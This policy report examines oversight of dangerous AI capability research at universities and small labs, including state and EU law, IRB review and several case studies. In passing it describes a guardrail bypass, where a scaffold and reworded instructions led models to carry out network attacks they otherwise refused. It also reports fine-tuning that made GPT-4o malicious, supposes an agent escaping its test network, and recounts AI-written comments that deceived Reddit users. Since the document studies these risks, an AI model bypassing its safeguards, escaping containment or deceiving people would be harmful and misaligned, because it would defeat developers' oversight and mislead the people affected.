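# Institutional oversight of dangerous capability research in universities and small AI labs

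## What dangerous capability research is and who does it

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the system acted without permission. Examples include hacking into computer networks and designing toxins. Dangerous capability research is any experiment that builds, draws out or measures such an ability, whether the researchers want to exploit it, understand it or defend against it. Most of this work is dual use, meaning that the same result can bring a benefit and do serious harm.

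The largest AI companies do a great deal of this research on their own models, but universities, non-profits and small companies do it too. For oversight purposes, a small lab is a company, non-profit or independent group that does AI research and falls below the size thresholds in the laws on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Those laws mostly don't apply to small labs and universities, so the job of reviewing their experiments falls to university ethics boards, committees modelled on biosafety review, funders, conferences and, very often, the researchers themselves.

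### Three routes to harm

The most direct route to harm is an accident during the experiment. Penetration testers, who attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, already face this risk. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) notes that a large scan can slow a network's services much as a deliberate flood of traffic would, and that an attack on a database can alter or destroy records. Using an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, adds to the risk because the agent can be unreliable and outsiders can manipulate it. Experiments can also involve bystanders, as when University of Zurich researchers tested AI-written persuasion on Reddit users without telling them.

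A project that ends without incident can still cause harm later if the researchers release its code or the model's weights (the trained parameters that determine how it behaves). Attackers use free tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This isn't evidence that academic code was involved, but academic code is just as easy to download.

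The remaining route is the spread of knowledge. Readers of a paper learn that something works and roughly how, which spares them most of the failed attempts. Lin and colleagues found that two existing agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused to attack the test network, while their own agent, running on the same underlying models, never refused. They attributed the difference to the software around the models and the wording of the instructions. This is a guardrail bypass, a way of making a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, and a reader can learn from it without downloading anything.

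The three routes can be closed off at different stages. A researcher can stop a runaway program while it is running, but nobody can recall model weights once they are out. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private machines where nobody can monitor them. Knowledge is even harder to contain because there is no file to trace.

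### The main kinds of experiment

The study by Lin and colleagues is a good example of research on autonomous hacking agents. The team, from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the company Gray Swan AI, had ten paid professionals and a set of AI agents search for security flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, is a scaffold, which is software that organises the work of existing language models. A supervisor model keeps a task list and assigns jobs to sub-agents, which probe several machines in parallel, and a separate module checks each suspected flaw before submission. The better of two ARTEMIS configurations reported 11 flaws, of which 9 were real, and outscored nine of the ten professionals. The IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked, so the score is a poor guide to how ARTEMIS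 would perform against defenders who tried to stop it.

Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones. In 2025 a team at the Arc Institute and Stanford used such models to design working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The design step is in silico research, meaning it happens only by computation, so a dangerous design stays a text file until someone makes the molecule. Hacking agents need no comparable physical step. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) worry that agents will make it easier to get from design to molecule. They warn that agents with access to chemistry, biology or automated experiments can lower the barriers to harm, and they want explicit limits on what an agent may authorise, a log of its actions and a human sign-off wherever it can trigger a physical experiment.

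Some researchers deliberately induce harmful behaviour in models, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 pieces of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans when asked questions unrelated to code. Several of the team worked at Truthful AI, a small non-profit. The experiment showed safety researchers that narrow fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour harmful more broadly, but others could use the same method to produce a harmful model.

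Self-modifying agents rewrite part of themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes one built at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its working descendants. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring. A second model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at programming tasks and proposes one improvement, which the parent writes into its own code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

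After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, up from 20% at the start. In a comparison run, the original agent wrote all the changes, so its descendants never modified themselves, and the score still reached 39%. Self-modification therefore accounts for only about a third of the gain. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout, and Zhang and colleagues left agents that retrain their own model to future work.

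The idea spread quickly. A group at KAUST, a Saudi university, produced the Huxley-Gödel Machine in the same year, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as a direct successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine and includes in the same line Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. Because Zhang and colleagues published their code along with their method, it is unclear from this history how much the later work owed to the code and how much to the idea.

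### Why little money suffices

The ARTEMIS and Darwin Gödel Machine teams rented existing models from commercial providers instead of training their own, and put their effort into the scaffold. A 16-hour run cost $291 with the cheaper ARTEMIS configuration, which outscored five of the ten professionals, and $944 with the configuration that came second overall. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks per run and, according to its paper, incurred significant fees to model providers, but it is still within reach of a funded university group.

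Renting leaves one outside check, because the provider can refuse requests or close an account. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, remove that check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the leading open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A small team can therefore start close to the frontier without paying for the original training.

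The lag is probably a little longer for hacking. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, gave a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

A lag of months can still mean a large gap in capability between open and closed models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. For oversight, how capable open models are matters more than how they rank against closed ones. Epoch AI's researchers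 used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users' browsers, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

Running costs are low too. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far into the simulated network as the other two, but at that price a team can afford many attempts.

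### Safety research and hazard at once

Measuring how well a model can hack requires getting it to hack, and the better researchers do this, the closer they come to building an attack tool. The hacking agent ARTEMIS is an example. The university fixed every vulnerability found during the study before publication, and the results gave defenders and regulators a realistic measure of what agents can do. Lin and colleagues then released the agent for anyone to use.

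They defend that choice on four grounds: offensive agents help defenders as well as attackers; the added risk is minimal, given what others have already released and how easy such tools are to build; regulators need evidence; and other researchers need to be able to reproduce the work. Most of the disagreement is about the added risk. If such tools are easy to build, withholding one protects very little. But the same paper presents ARTEMIS as far better than the existing agents it competed with, and the larger that advantage is, the more its release adds to what attackers can do. The argument can also justify each release individually, since every team can cite the one before, even as the number of free attack tools keeps growing.

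Practitioners have a similar disagreement. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both could be right about different defenders, because a technology company can start using a new model within hours, while most hospitals have no one on staff to do it.

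Researchers with good intentions cannot control what other people do with their results, and they may produce a larger capability than they intended. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with rewards for finding security flaws, which is a defensive skill. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model also more than doubled its predecessor's score on a test of building attacks, which the company had not intended, and that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the risk. Z.ai is not a small lab, but any group that fine-tunes a model to improve one skill can improve a related one as well.

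Agent code that looks modest when it is released can also become more capable, and so more hazardous, each time somebody else publishes a better model. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model in their best self-modified agent, its score rose from 50% to 59.5% with no further work on the scaffold. The newer model scored only 19% in the original scaffold.

### Where someone can check a project

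A project passes six points at which someone could ask for changes or stop it.

| Point | Who holds the check |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The principal investigator (PI), who leads the project and answers for it, and an ethics or biosafety-style committee if the project meets its criteria |
| Funding | The funder, or a university panel with power to hold back the grant |
| Experiment | The team itself, with the staff who run the network or laboratory |
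| Release of code or weights | The team or its employer, and the platform that hosts the files |
| Publication | Conference reviewers and journal editors |
| After an accident | The researchers who report it, and the institution or authority that receives the report |

Reviewers lack information at the early checks. Anyone reviewing the Darwin Gödel Machine as a proposal could have approved only a procedure, because the agents it would produce did not exist yet. Zhang and colleagues said they did not need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the US committee that reviews risks to people who take part in research, because no people took part. The ARTEMIS study did have IRB approval, which its ethics statement ties to the ten professionals' consent, the recordings of their screens and the privacy of their data. The network's safety depended on the university's rules for security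 testing, the IT staff and the team.

During the experiment, a team member watched every ARTEMIS session, the IT department monitored the network, and the team could kill the agent's process, shut down its machine or cut its connection. Lin and colleagues report that nothing went outside the agreed limits. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in isolated environments with strict time limits, and its archive preserved every change to the code for later inspection.

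An outside check would matter most at release, because that is the last chance to keep the files private. In both projects, the researchers themselves judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Zhang and colleagues promised to leave out components that grant elevated access to a computer and to ship the code with an isolated environment switched on by default. The isolated environment protects careful users from accidents, but a careless or malicious user can switch it off.

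## Which AI developers national laws cover, and which they leave out

Laws on frontier AI could provide an outside check before a team releases dangerous code or weights, but each law covers only developers who meet certain criteria. The usual criterion is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. A compute threshold is useful because developers can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

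### Three American states, one threshold

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material change by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold.

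Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers whose gross revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a start-up that had raised billions but sold nothing would have only the duties that apply to every frontier developer.

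The definition leaves out most of the research described so far. A team that builds a scaffold around a rented model does not train a model, so the ARTEMIS and Darwin Gödel Machine teams would have had a count of zero. A biological design model may also fall outside the definition, because a data set that contains only DNA is arguably not broad, however much compute the training took.

It is less clear whether California's law covers a small lab that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model. The law counts the computing power used in the original training run, so if that run passed 10²⁶ operations, the fine-tuned model's total does too. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. A lab that did only the fine-tuning hasn't, so the law probably doesn't cover it.

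The reporting duty works similarly. If a university's agent, running on a rented frontier model, escaped and caused a disaster, the company that trained the model would have to report it. The university team could use the state's reporting form, but only as members of the public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Section 1426 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share computing power. The university exemption remained after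 the amendments and was still in the code on 8 August 2026, when Public.Law last checked *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426*.

This exemption does not cover universities outside New York, independent non-profits, or companies that spin out of universities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that California has no such exemption. The difference matters little, because no university is likely to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

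Universities nevertheless took part in a campaign against the bill. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported that a group of technology companies and academic institutions spent tens of thousands of dollars on advertisements against it, and that the ads may have reached more than two million people.

The original bill for New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A distilled model is a small model trained to imitate a larger one, which can make it more capable than its own training compute would suggest. The change therefore matters for smaller developers.

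Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which has the same thresholds and also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not exempt universities, but its definition of a "person" covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups, so a state university could argue that the act does not apply to it. From 2028, large frontier developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Giving outsiders access to a frontier model mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deployment under the act, so a company can give a university team such access without first publishing a report.

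In both New York and Illinois, the fines for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations has legal duties, but neither state's act sets a fine for neglecting them.

Federal action could undo these laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suggests several ways to challenge state AI laws, including through the Federal Trade Commission, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explained. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the thresholds stand unless Congress or a court removes them.

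### The EU AI Act and its research exemptions

The EU AI Act also covers smaller models. Its main rules for model developers apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A company that puts such a model on the market must produce technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

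The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, a category for frontier models whose failures could affect the whole EU market. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who break these rules.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. None of the American state laws has an equivalent provision. The EU test compares a model with the best models overall, so a mid-sized model that was unusually good at one dangerous task might not qualify.

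Universities influenced where the Commission set the lower threshold. The Commission had first proposed a different figure, and its examples included several models trained with less than 10²³ FLOP. According to a footnote in the guidelines, the Commission decided that these models were not typical of what the act should cover because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research.

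Biological design models also mostly fall outside the rules. They generate DNA or protein sequences, not language, so they don't meet the rule of thumb at any size. The guidelines don't discuss them, but they do exclude a model of weather or physical systems even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. At least one of these exemptions will usually cover a university experiment that stays inside the university.

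The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a model is placed on the market. The Commission considers this to happen when the model first becomes available in the EU, whether through an online interface, a download, a cloud service or another product. Internal use can count too, if it is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights. It is unclear whether a free download from a university counts, because the act defines making a model available as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or unpaid. A research group with no commercial activity could argue that its upload falls outside that definition.

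The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, even if the team releases nothing. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which deals with medical AI, suggests that installing a system in a hospital for technical checks unrelated to its clinical purpose may still count as development. Use closer to that purpose could be real-world testing. The paper also lists ways a developer might avoid the rule, such as deploying the system abroad, feeding live data into a simulation or splitting a model across several systems.

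The ARTEMIS study shows that an experiment could lose both of the EU AI Act's research exemptions without anyone having to review it. A trial on a live university network would look a lot like real-world testing, which one of the exemptions does not cover. The team could still have claimed the other, Article 2(6), if research was the only purpose. If that had failed too, the act would have applied, but its heaviest duties for AI systems concern listed high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices. A tool that looks for security flaws is not clearly on that list.

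Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that research should in any event follow recognised ethical and professional standards. It names no body to check this, so checking is left to whatever committee the institution has. The boundaries of the exemptions are also unsettled. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, reports that stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on both exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and product development.

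Under the Commission's guidelines, a team that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Often the team can't know the original's compute, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines then supply fixed thresholds. These are a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

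The rule is meant to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but compute is a poor guide to systemic risk. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o malicious with very little fine-tuning, and a team could remove a model's safeguards with similarly little effort.

### The biological threshold that the US repealed

The US federal government briefly had a lower reporting threshold for biological models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models, including how they secured the models and how the models performed in safety tests. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations used in training, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

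The figure was lower for biological models because they are much smaller than language models and their possible harm has little to do with how well they write or reason. It was still a crude test, since the same figure would have applied to a model of crop genes and a model of human viruses. The order also placed the reporting duty on companies, so a university that trained such a model might not have had to report it.

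President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No federal reporting duty with a compute threshold has replaced it, and the three state laws adopted the order's general compute threshold but not its biological one. The US life-sciences policy of July 2026 covers some of the same danger, but its coverage depends on what an experiment does to a biological agent, and it sets no limit on training compute.

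### Export control, and the position in the UK

US export controls apply to small labs and universities as much as to large companies. They restrict the transfer of listed goods, software and technology to other countries, and sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the US can count as an export. Unless an exception applies, a research group with international students could need a licence for ordinary work.

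Under the fundamental research exclusion, the Export Administration Regulations do not cover technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The idea goes back to a 1985 presidential directive, which made classification the government's main tool for restricting federally funded basic research.

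A team can lose the exclusion by letting a sponsor block publication, but it can allow the sponsor a short review to protect a patent or confidential information. The exclusion doesn't cover equipment or allow a team to share controlled technology it received from someone else.

Export regulations exclude published research, so a team that publishes everything stays outside them. Awkwardly, if a team withholds the most hazardous part, that part can become subject to the regulations because the team no longer intends to publish it. Much unpublished software still needs no licence for most destinations, but the cautious team has to find out whether its own does. The exclusion was designed to keep science open, and it doesn't help a team decide what to withhold.

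The UK has no statute aimed at frontier AI. Since its 2023 white paper, the government has let existing regulators apply general principles within their own fields. In 2024 it announced plans for a law covering developers of the most powerful models, but no such law has followed, and it would not have covered small labs. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand access.

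British researchers still have to obey general law. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, whether the intruder is a company, a student or an agent's operator. The Act also makes it an offence to supply a tool in the belief that someone is likely to use it for such a crime, which could matter to a team that releases a hacking agent. The US also has a federal law against unauthorised access. These laws can be used to punish a reckless experiment, but they don't make anyone responsible for reviewing it beforehand. China does require review committees, which a later section covers.

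### Two worked examples

A cluster of 512 Nvidia H100 chips would be a large one for a university. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations per second, at a numerical precision common in training. In practice a training run might achieve 40% of that, because chips sit idle while data moves between them. Sixty days contain 5.184 million seconds, so the total is:

512 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP

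The 60-day run uses about a hundredth of the compute at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The same cluster would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than 15 years to reach 10²⁶. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the 60-day run costs about $1.5 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. New York exempts its universities from its law, but they could hardly afford a run large enough for the law to apply.

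The training run does exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. If the model generated language and the team put it on the market, the team would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, plus technical documentation unless the model qualified as open source. These rules would not require the team to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

Fine-tuning takes far less. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word. About two of the six go into processing the token and about four into working out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters and one billion tokens of new training data:

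6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform that many operations in about a day and a half.

| Threshold | FLOP | 60-day training run | Fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | 10²⁶ | 1% of the line | 0.0004% |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 10% of the line | 0.004% |
| EU rule of thumb for general-purpose models | 10²³ | 10 times the line | 0.4% |
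| Order 14110, biological models (revoked) | 10²³ | 10 times the line | 0.4% |

The one-third rule doesn't cover the fine-tuning run either. The original training run and the fine-tuning run involve the same number of parameters, so the ratio of their compute depends only on the number of tokens. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need about 5 trillion to pass one third. The example uses one billion, about one five-thousandth of that.

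The US no longer has the order's biological threshold, which the Arc Institute's Evo 2 would have exceeded. Evo 2, released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the same formula, its training took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 22 times the order's biological threshold but only about 2% of the threshold that the states use now.

### Should small developers be exempt?

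Cost is the most practical reason to exempt small developers, but it better justifies giving them fewer duties than giving them none. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". An annual audit like the one Illinois requires could take a large share of the budget for a $1.5 million training run, and a five-person non-profit has nobody to write a risk framework. But the same laws also contain cheaper duties. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to publish a few facts about its model and report serious incidents, which a university group could also manage.

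Supporters of an exemption also appeal to academic freedom. Officials who had to approve experiments in advance could delay or block unwelcome research. Security researchers would have particular reason to worry, because their work is finding faults in other people's products. This is a good argument against licensing, but a much weaker one against the current state laws, because publishing a report or disclosing an accident doesn't stop anyone from doing research. Universities already accept much stronger controls on work with dangerous pathogens.

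The remaining argument, that small developers can't build anything very dangerous, doesn't hold for ARTEMIS, whose makers trained no model, or for teams that start from a strong open-weight model. It was reasonable when ability depended mostly on the size of a team's own training run, but it is now doubtful even for models trained from scratch. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of 2024 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times the university run above. The company claimed results comparable to those of leading closed models at the time.

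Critics of size thresholds conclude that the law should cover models based on their capabilities. California's legislators partly agreed, writing that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. But the yearly review in SB 53 is unlikely to lead to coverage based on capability. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions, with the stated aim of keeping them focused on frontier models and well-resourced developers. A review that follows this aim could raise the compute threshold as the frontier advances, leaving even more developers below it.

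Nobody can apply a capability test before training, and measuring capability is itself dangerous capability research. The test would also cover a very large number of people, because anyone who downloads a strong open-weight model has a capable system. Compute is easier to estimate and check. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy but still considers it the most suitable one for now.

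Attaching duties to particular acts, whatever the size of the team, would be more workable. A law could require an independent review before a team runs an attacking agent on a live network, connects a model to laboratory equipment or releases weights that it has tuned for hacking. The EU's rules on real-world testing already work this way, although they don't guarantee a review. Most teams would know when they were about to do one of these things, whereas they can't know what abilities a model will have. Enforcement would still be difficult. An inspector can find a data centre that holds tens of thousands of chips, but a fine-tuning run on eight chips looks like any other job on a university cluster, and the authorities would usually learn of it only if the researchers told them.

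## Human-subjects review and its limits

Most American research universities have an institutional review board (IRB), which can stop a study before it starts. IRBs work under the Common Rule, a regulation federal agencies first published in 1991 and revised heavily in 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule grew out of the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on people. IRBs review little dangerous capability research because they exist to protect the people who take part in studies.

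### The path through the Common Rule

The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr newsletter, 2026) adds that a sponsor or journal can insist on review. Many universities send all their research on people to the same board, whoever pays for it. A small, privately funded company usually has no duty to seek review, although it can hire a commercial IRB.

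If the rule applies, the university first has to decide whether the project is research. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Under this definition, a team that runs a hacking agent on its own network in order to publish a comparison of agents is doing research, while an IT department that does so to find weak spots is doing maintenance.

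The next question is whether the project involves a human subject. A human subject is a living person about whom the researcher either gathers information through intervention or interaction, or handles identifiable private information. Any communication counts as interaction. Information is identifiable if the researcher could readily work out whose it is, so a human genome with the name removed normally doesn't count. Most research on dangerous capabilities falls outside human-subjects review at this step, because it involves models, code or virus sequences and no people.

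A project with human subjects may still be exempt. The eight exempt categories include many surveys and interviews, some research on publicly available data, and "benign behavioral interventions". These interventions are brief, harmless procedures with adults who agree in advance, such as playing an online game. If the researchers deceive the participants, this exemption holds only if the participants agreed beforehand to being misled.

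Everything else goes to the board, which has at least five members. At least one must be a scientist, one a non-scientist and one a person with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a project, demand changes or reject it. Certain studies that pose no more risk than daily life can go to a single reviewer, who can approve but not reject them. The board can invite outside specialists, who don't vote. Once a project is approved, the team needs the board's approval to change the design, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to participants.

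### What a board may weigh

Section 46.111 of the regulation sets the criteria for approval. Risks to subjects must be as low as sound research design allows, and reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under paragraph (a)(2), the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks.

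The regulation's example of a long-range effect is an effect on public policy, which suggests that the clause is meant to stop a board from blocking a study of policing or drug use because its members dislike what politicians might do with the findings. But the clause also excludes the main worry about a hacking agent or a toxin model, which is what other people will do with it. A board therefore counts the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour without weighing the harm that somebody could do with it.

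How far the clause reaches depends on what "long-range" means. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, interprets the term using causal proximity, meaning how directly a harm follows from the research. In one of its examples, a study examines aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. The board should consider that the study could directly stigmatise those families, but not that it could lead a government to put such families under surveillance, because that would happen only through a chain of later decisions.

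On this reading, the clause doesn't stop a board from considering an accident. If an agent escaped from a test network and damaged a hospital's computers, the harm would follow directly from the experiment. But the approval criteria mention only risks to subjects, and the hospital isn't one. The general rules cover other people only after something has gone wrong, when the institution must report unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others". Harm from released code or published methods depends instead on a stranger's decision to attack, so under SACHRP's test it would almost certainly fall outside the board's responsibility.

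### One agent, two experiments

Suppose a federally funded university team builds an agent that breaks into computer networks. In the first experiment, the team runs it against 50 virtual machines in a closed laboratory network with invented user accounts. In the second, 20 volunteers work on the same network, and the agent sends them phishing emails to trick them into giving up their passwords.

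| Step | Machines only | With 20 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it research? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a human subject? | No, so the path ends | Yes, because the agent writes to people and the team records their responses |
| Is it exempt? | Does not arise | Possibly, if the volunteers agree in advance to be misled and the team records no identities |
| What does the board weigh? | Nothing | Consent, stress, embarrassment and privacy |
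| Could the agent escape, and will the team release it? | Nobody on the board asks | Not among the criteria for approval |

The agent is equally dangerous in both experiments. The second goes to a board, or at least to the staff member who confirms exemptions, because it involves volunteers, and the review focuses on how they will feel when they learn that they fell for a fake email. A sensible board member might also ask how well the network is isolated, but the team could meet every criterion for approval without having a good answer.

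If an agent tested on a live network copies a staff database, it has obtained identifiable private information, and a review board could reasonably treat the staff as human subjects also. The ARTEMIS team's approval, however, concerned the ten professionals.

### Minnesota: the board came late

Security research also involved unwitting people before the current wave of AI agents. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent patches (proposed code changes) to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The patches looked like small repairs but were meant to introduce security flaws. The researchers sent them under false identities, according to an investigation by Linux's Technical Advisory Board quoted by the kernel developer Machek (2021). They wanted to test whether an attacker could get a vulnerability past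 the maintainers, the volunteers and employees who check each change.

Wheeler (2021) complained on a security mailing list that the team had run the experiment before consulting its IRB, and that the board had then approved it anyway. The researchers said they had not thought they needed approval because they had studied the patching process rather than individuals and had collected no personal information. By their account, the board agreed that this was not human research and gave them an exemption letter.

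That decision is hard to reconcile with the rule. The researchers communicated with living people, deceived them and recorded how they responded. The exemption for harmless interventions would not have applied, because nobody had agreed to be misled. The board's best argument would have been that, under the rule's words "about whom", the study was about a process rather than the maintainers who operated it. The same argument could keep a great deal of security research out of review.

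On 21 April 2021, after another batch of faulty patches from the University of Minnesota, the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned the university from contributing. Its computer science department suspended the research that day and promised to investigate how it had been approved, according to the university's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). AskWoody's *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches* reproduced the open letter in which the researchers apologised three days later for failing to get the community's permission. They also withdrew their paper. Kernel developers spent about a month reviewing the university's earlier patches and removing or repairing the bad ones, according to Slashdot's *Linux 5.13 Reverts and Fixes Problematic University of Minnesota Patches*.

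The Linux maintainers lost time and trust, and an IRB could have weighed both if it had treated the maintainers as human subjects. Linux users had the most to lose from a successful patch, but they were not subjects on any reading. The board also could not have considered the risk that a real attacker would copy the method.

### Zurich: advice that the researchers could ignore

The University of Zurich's experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used language models to write comments without telling anyone. They posted 1,783, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The invented commenters included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, the forum's moderators told Retraction Watch (*Experiment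 using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers found the AI three to six times more successful than humans at changing people's minds.

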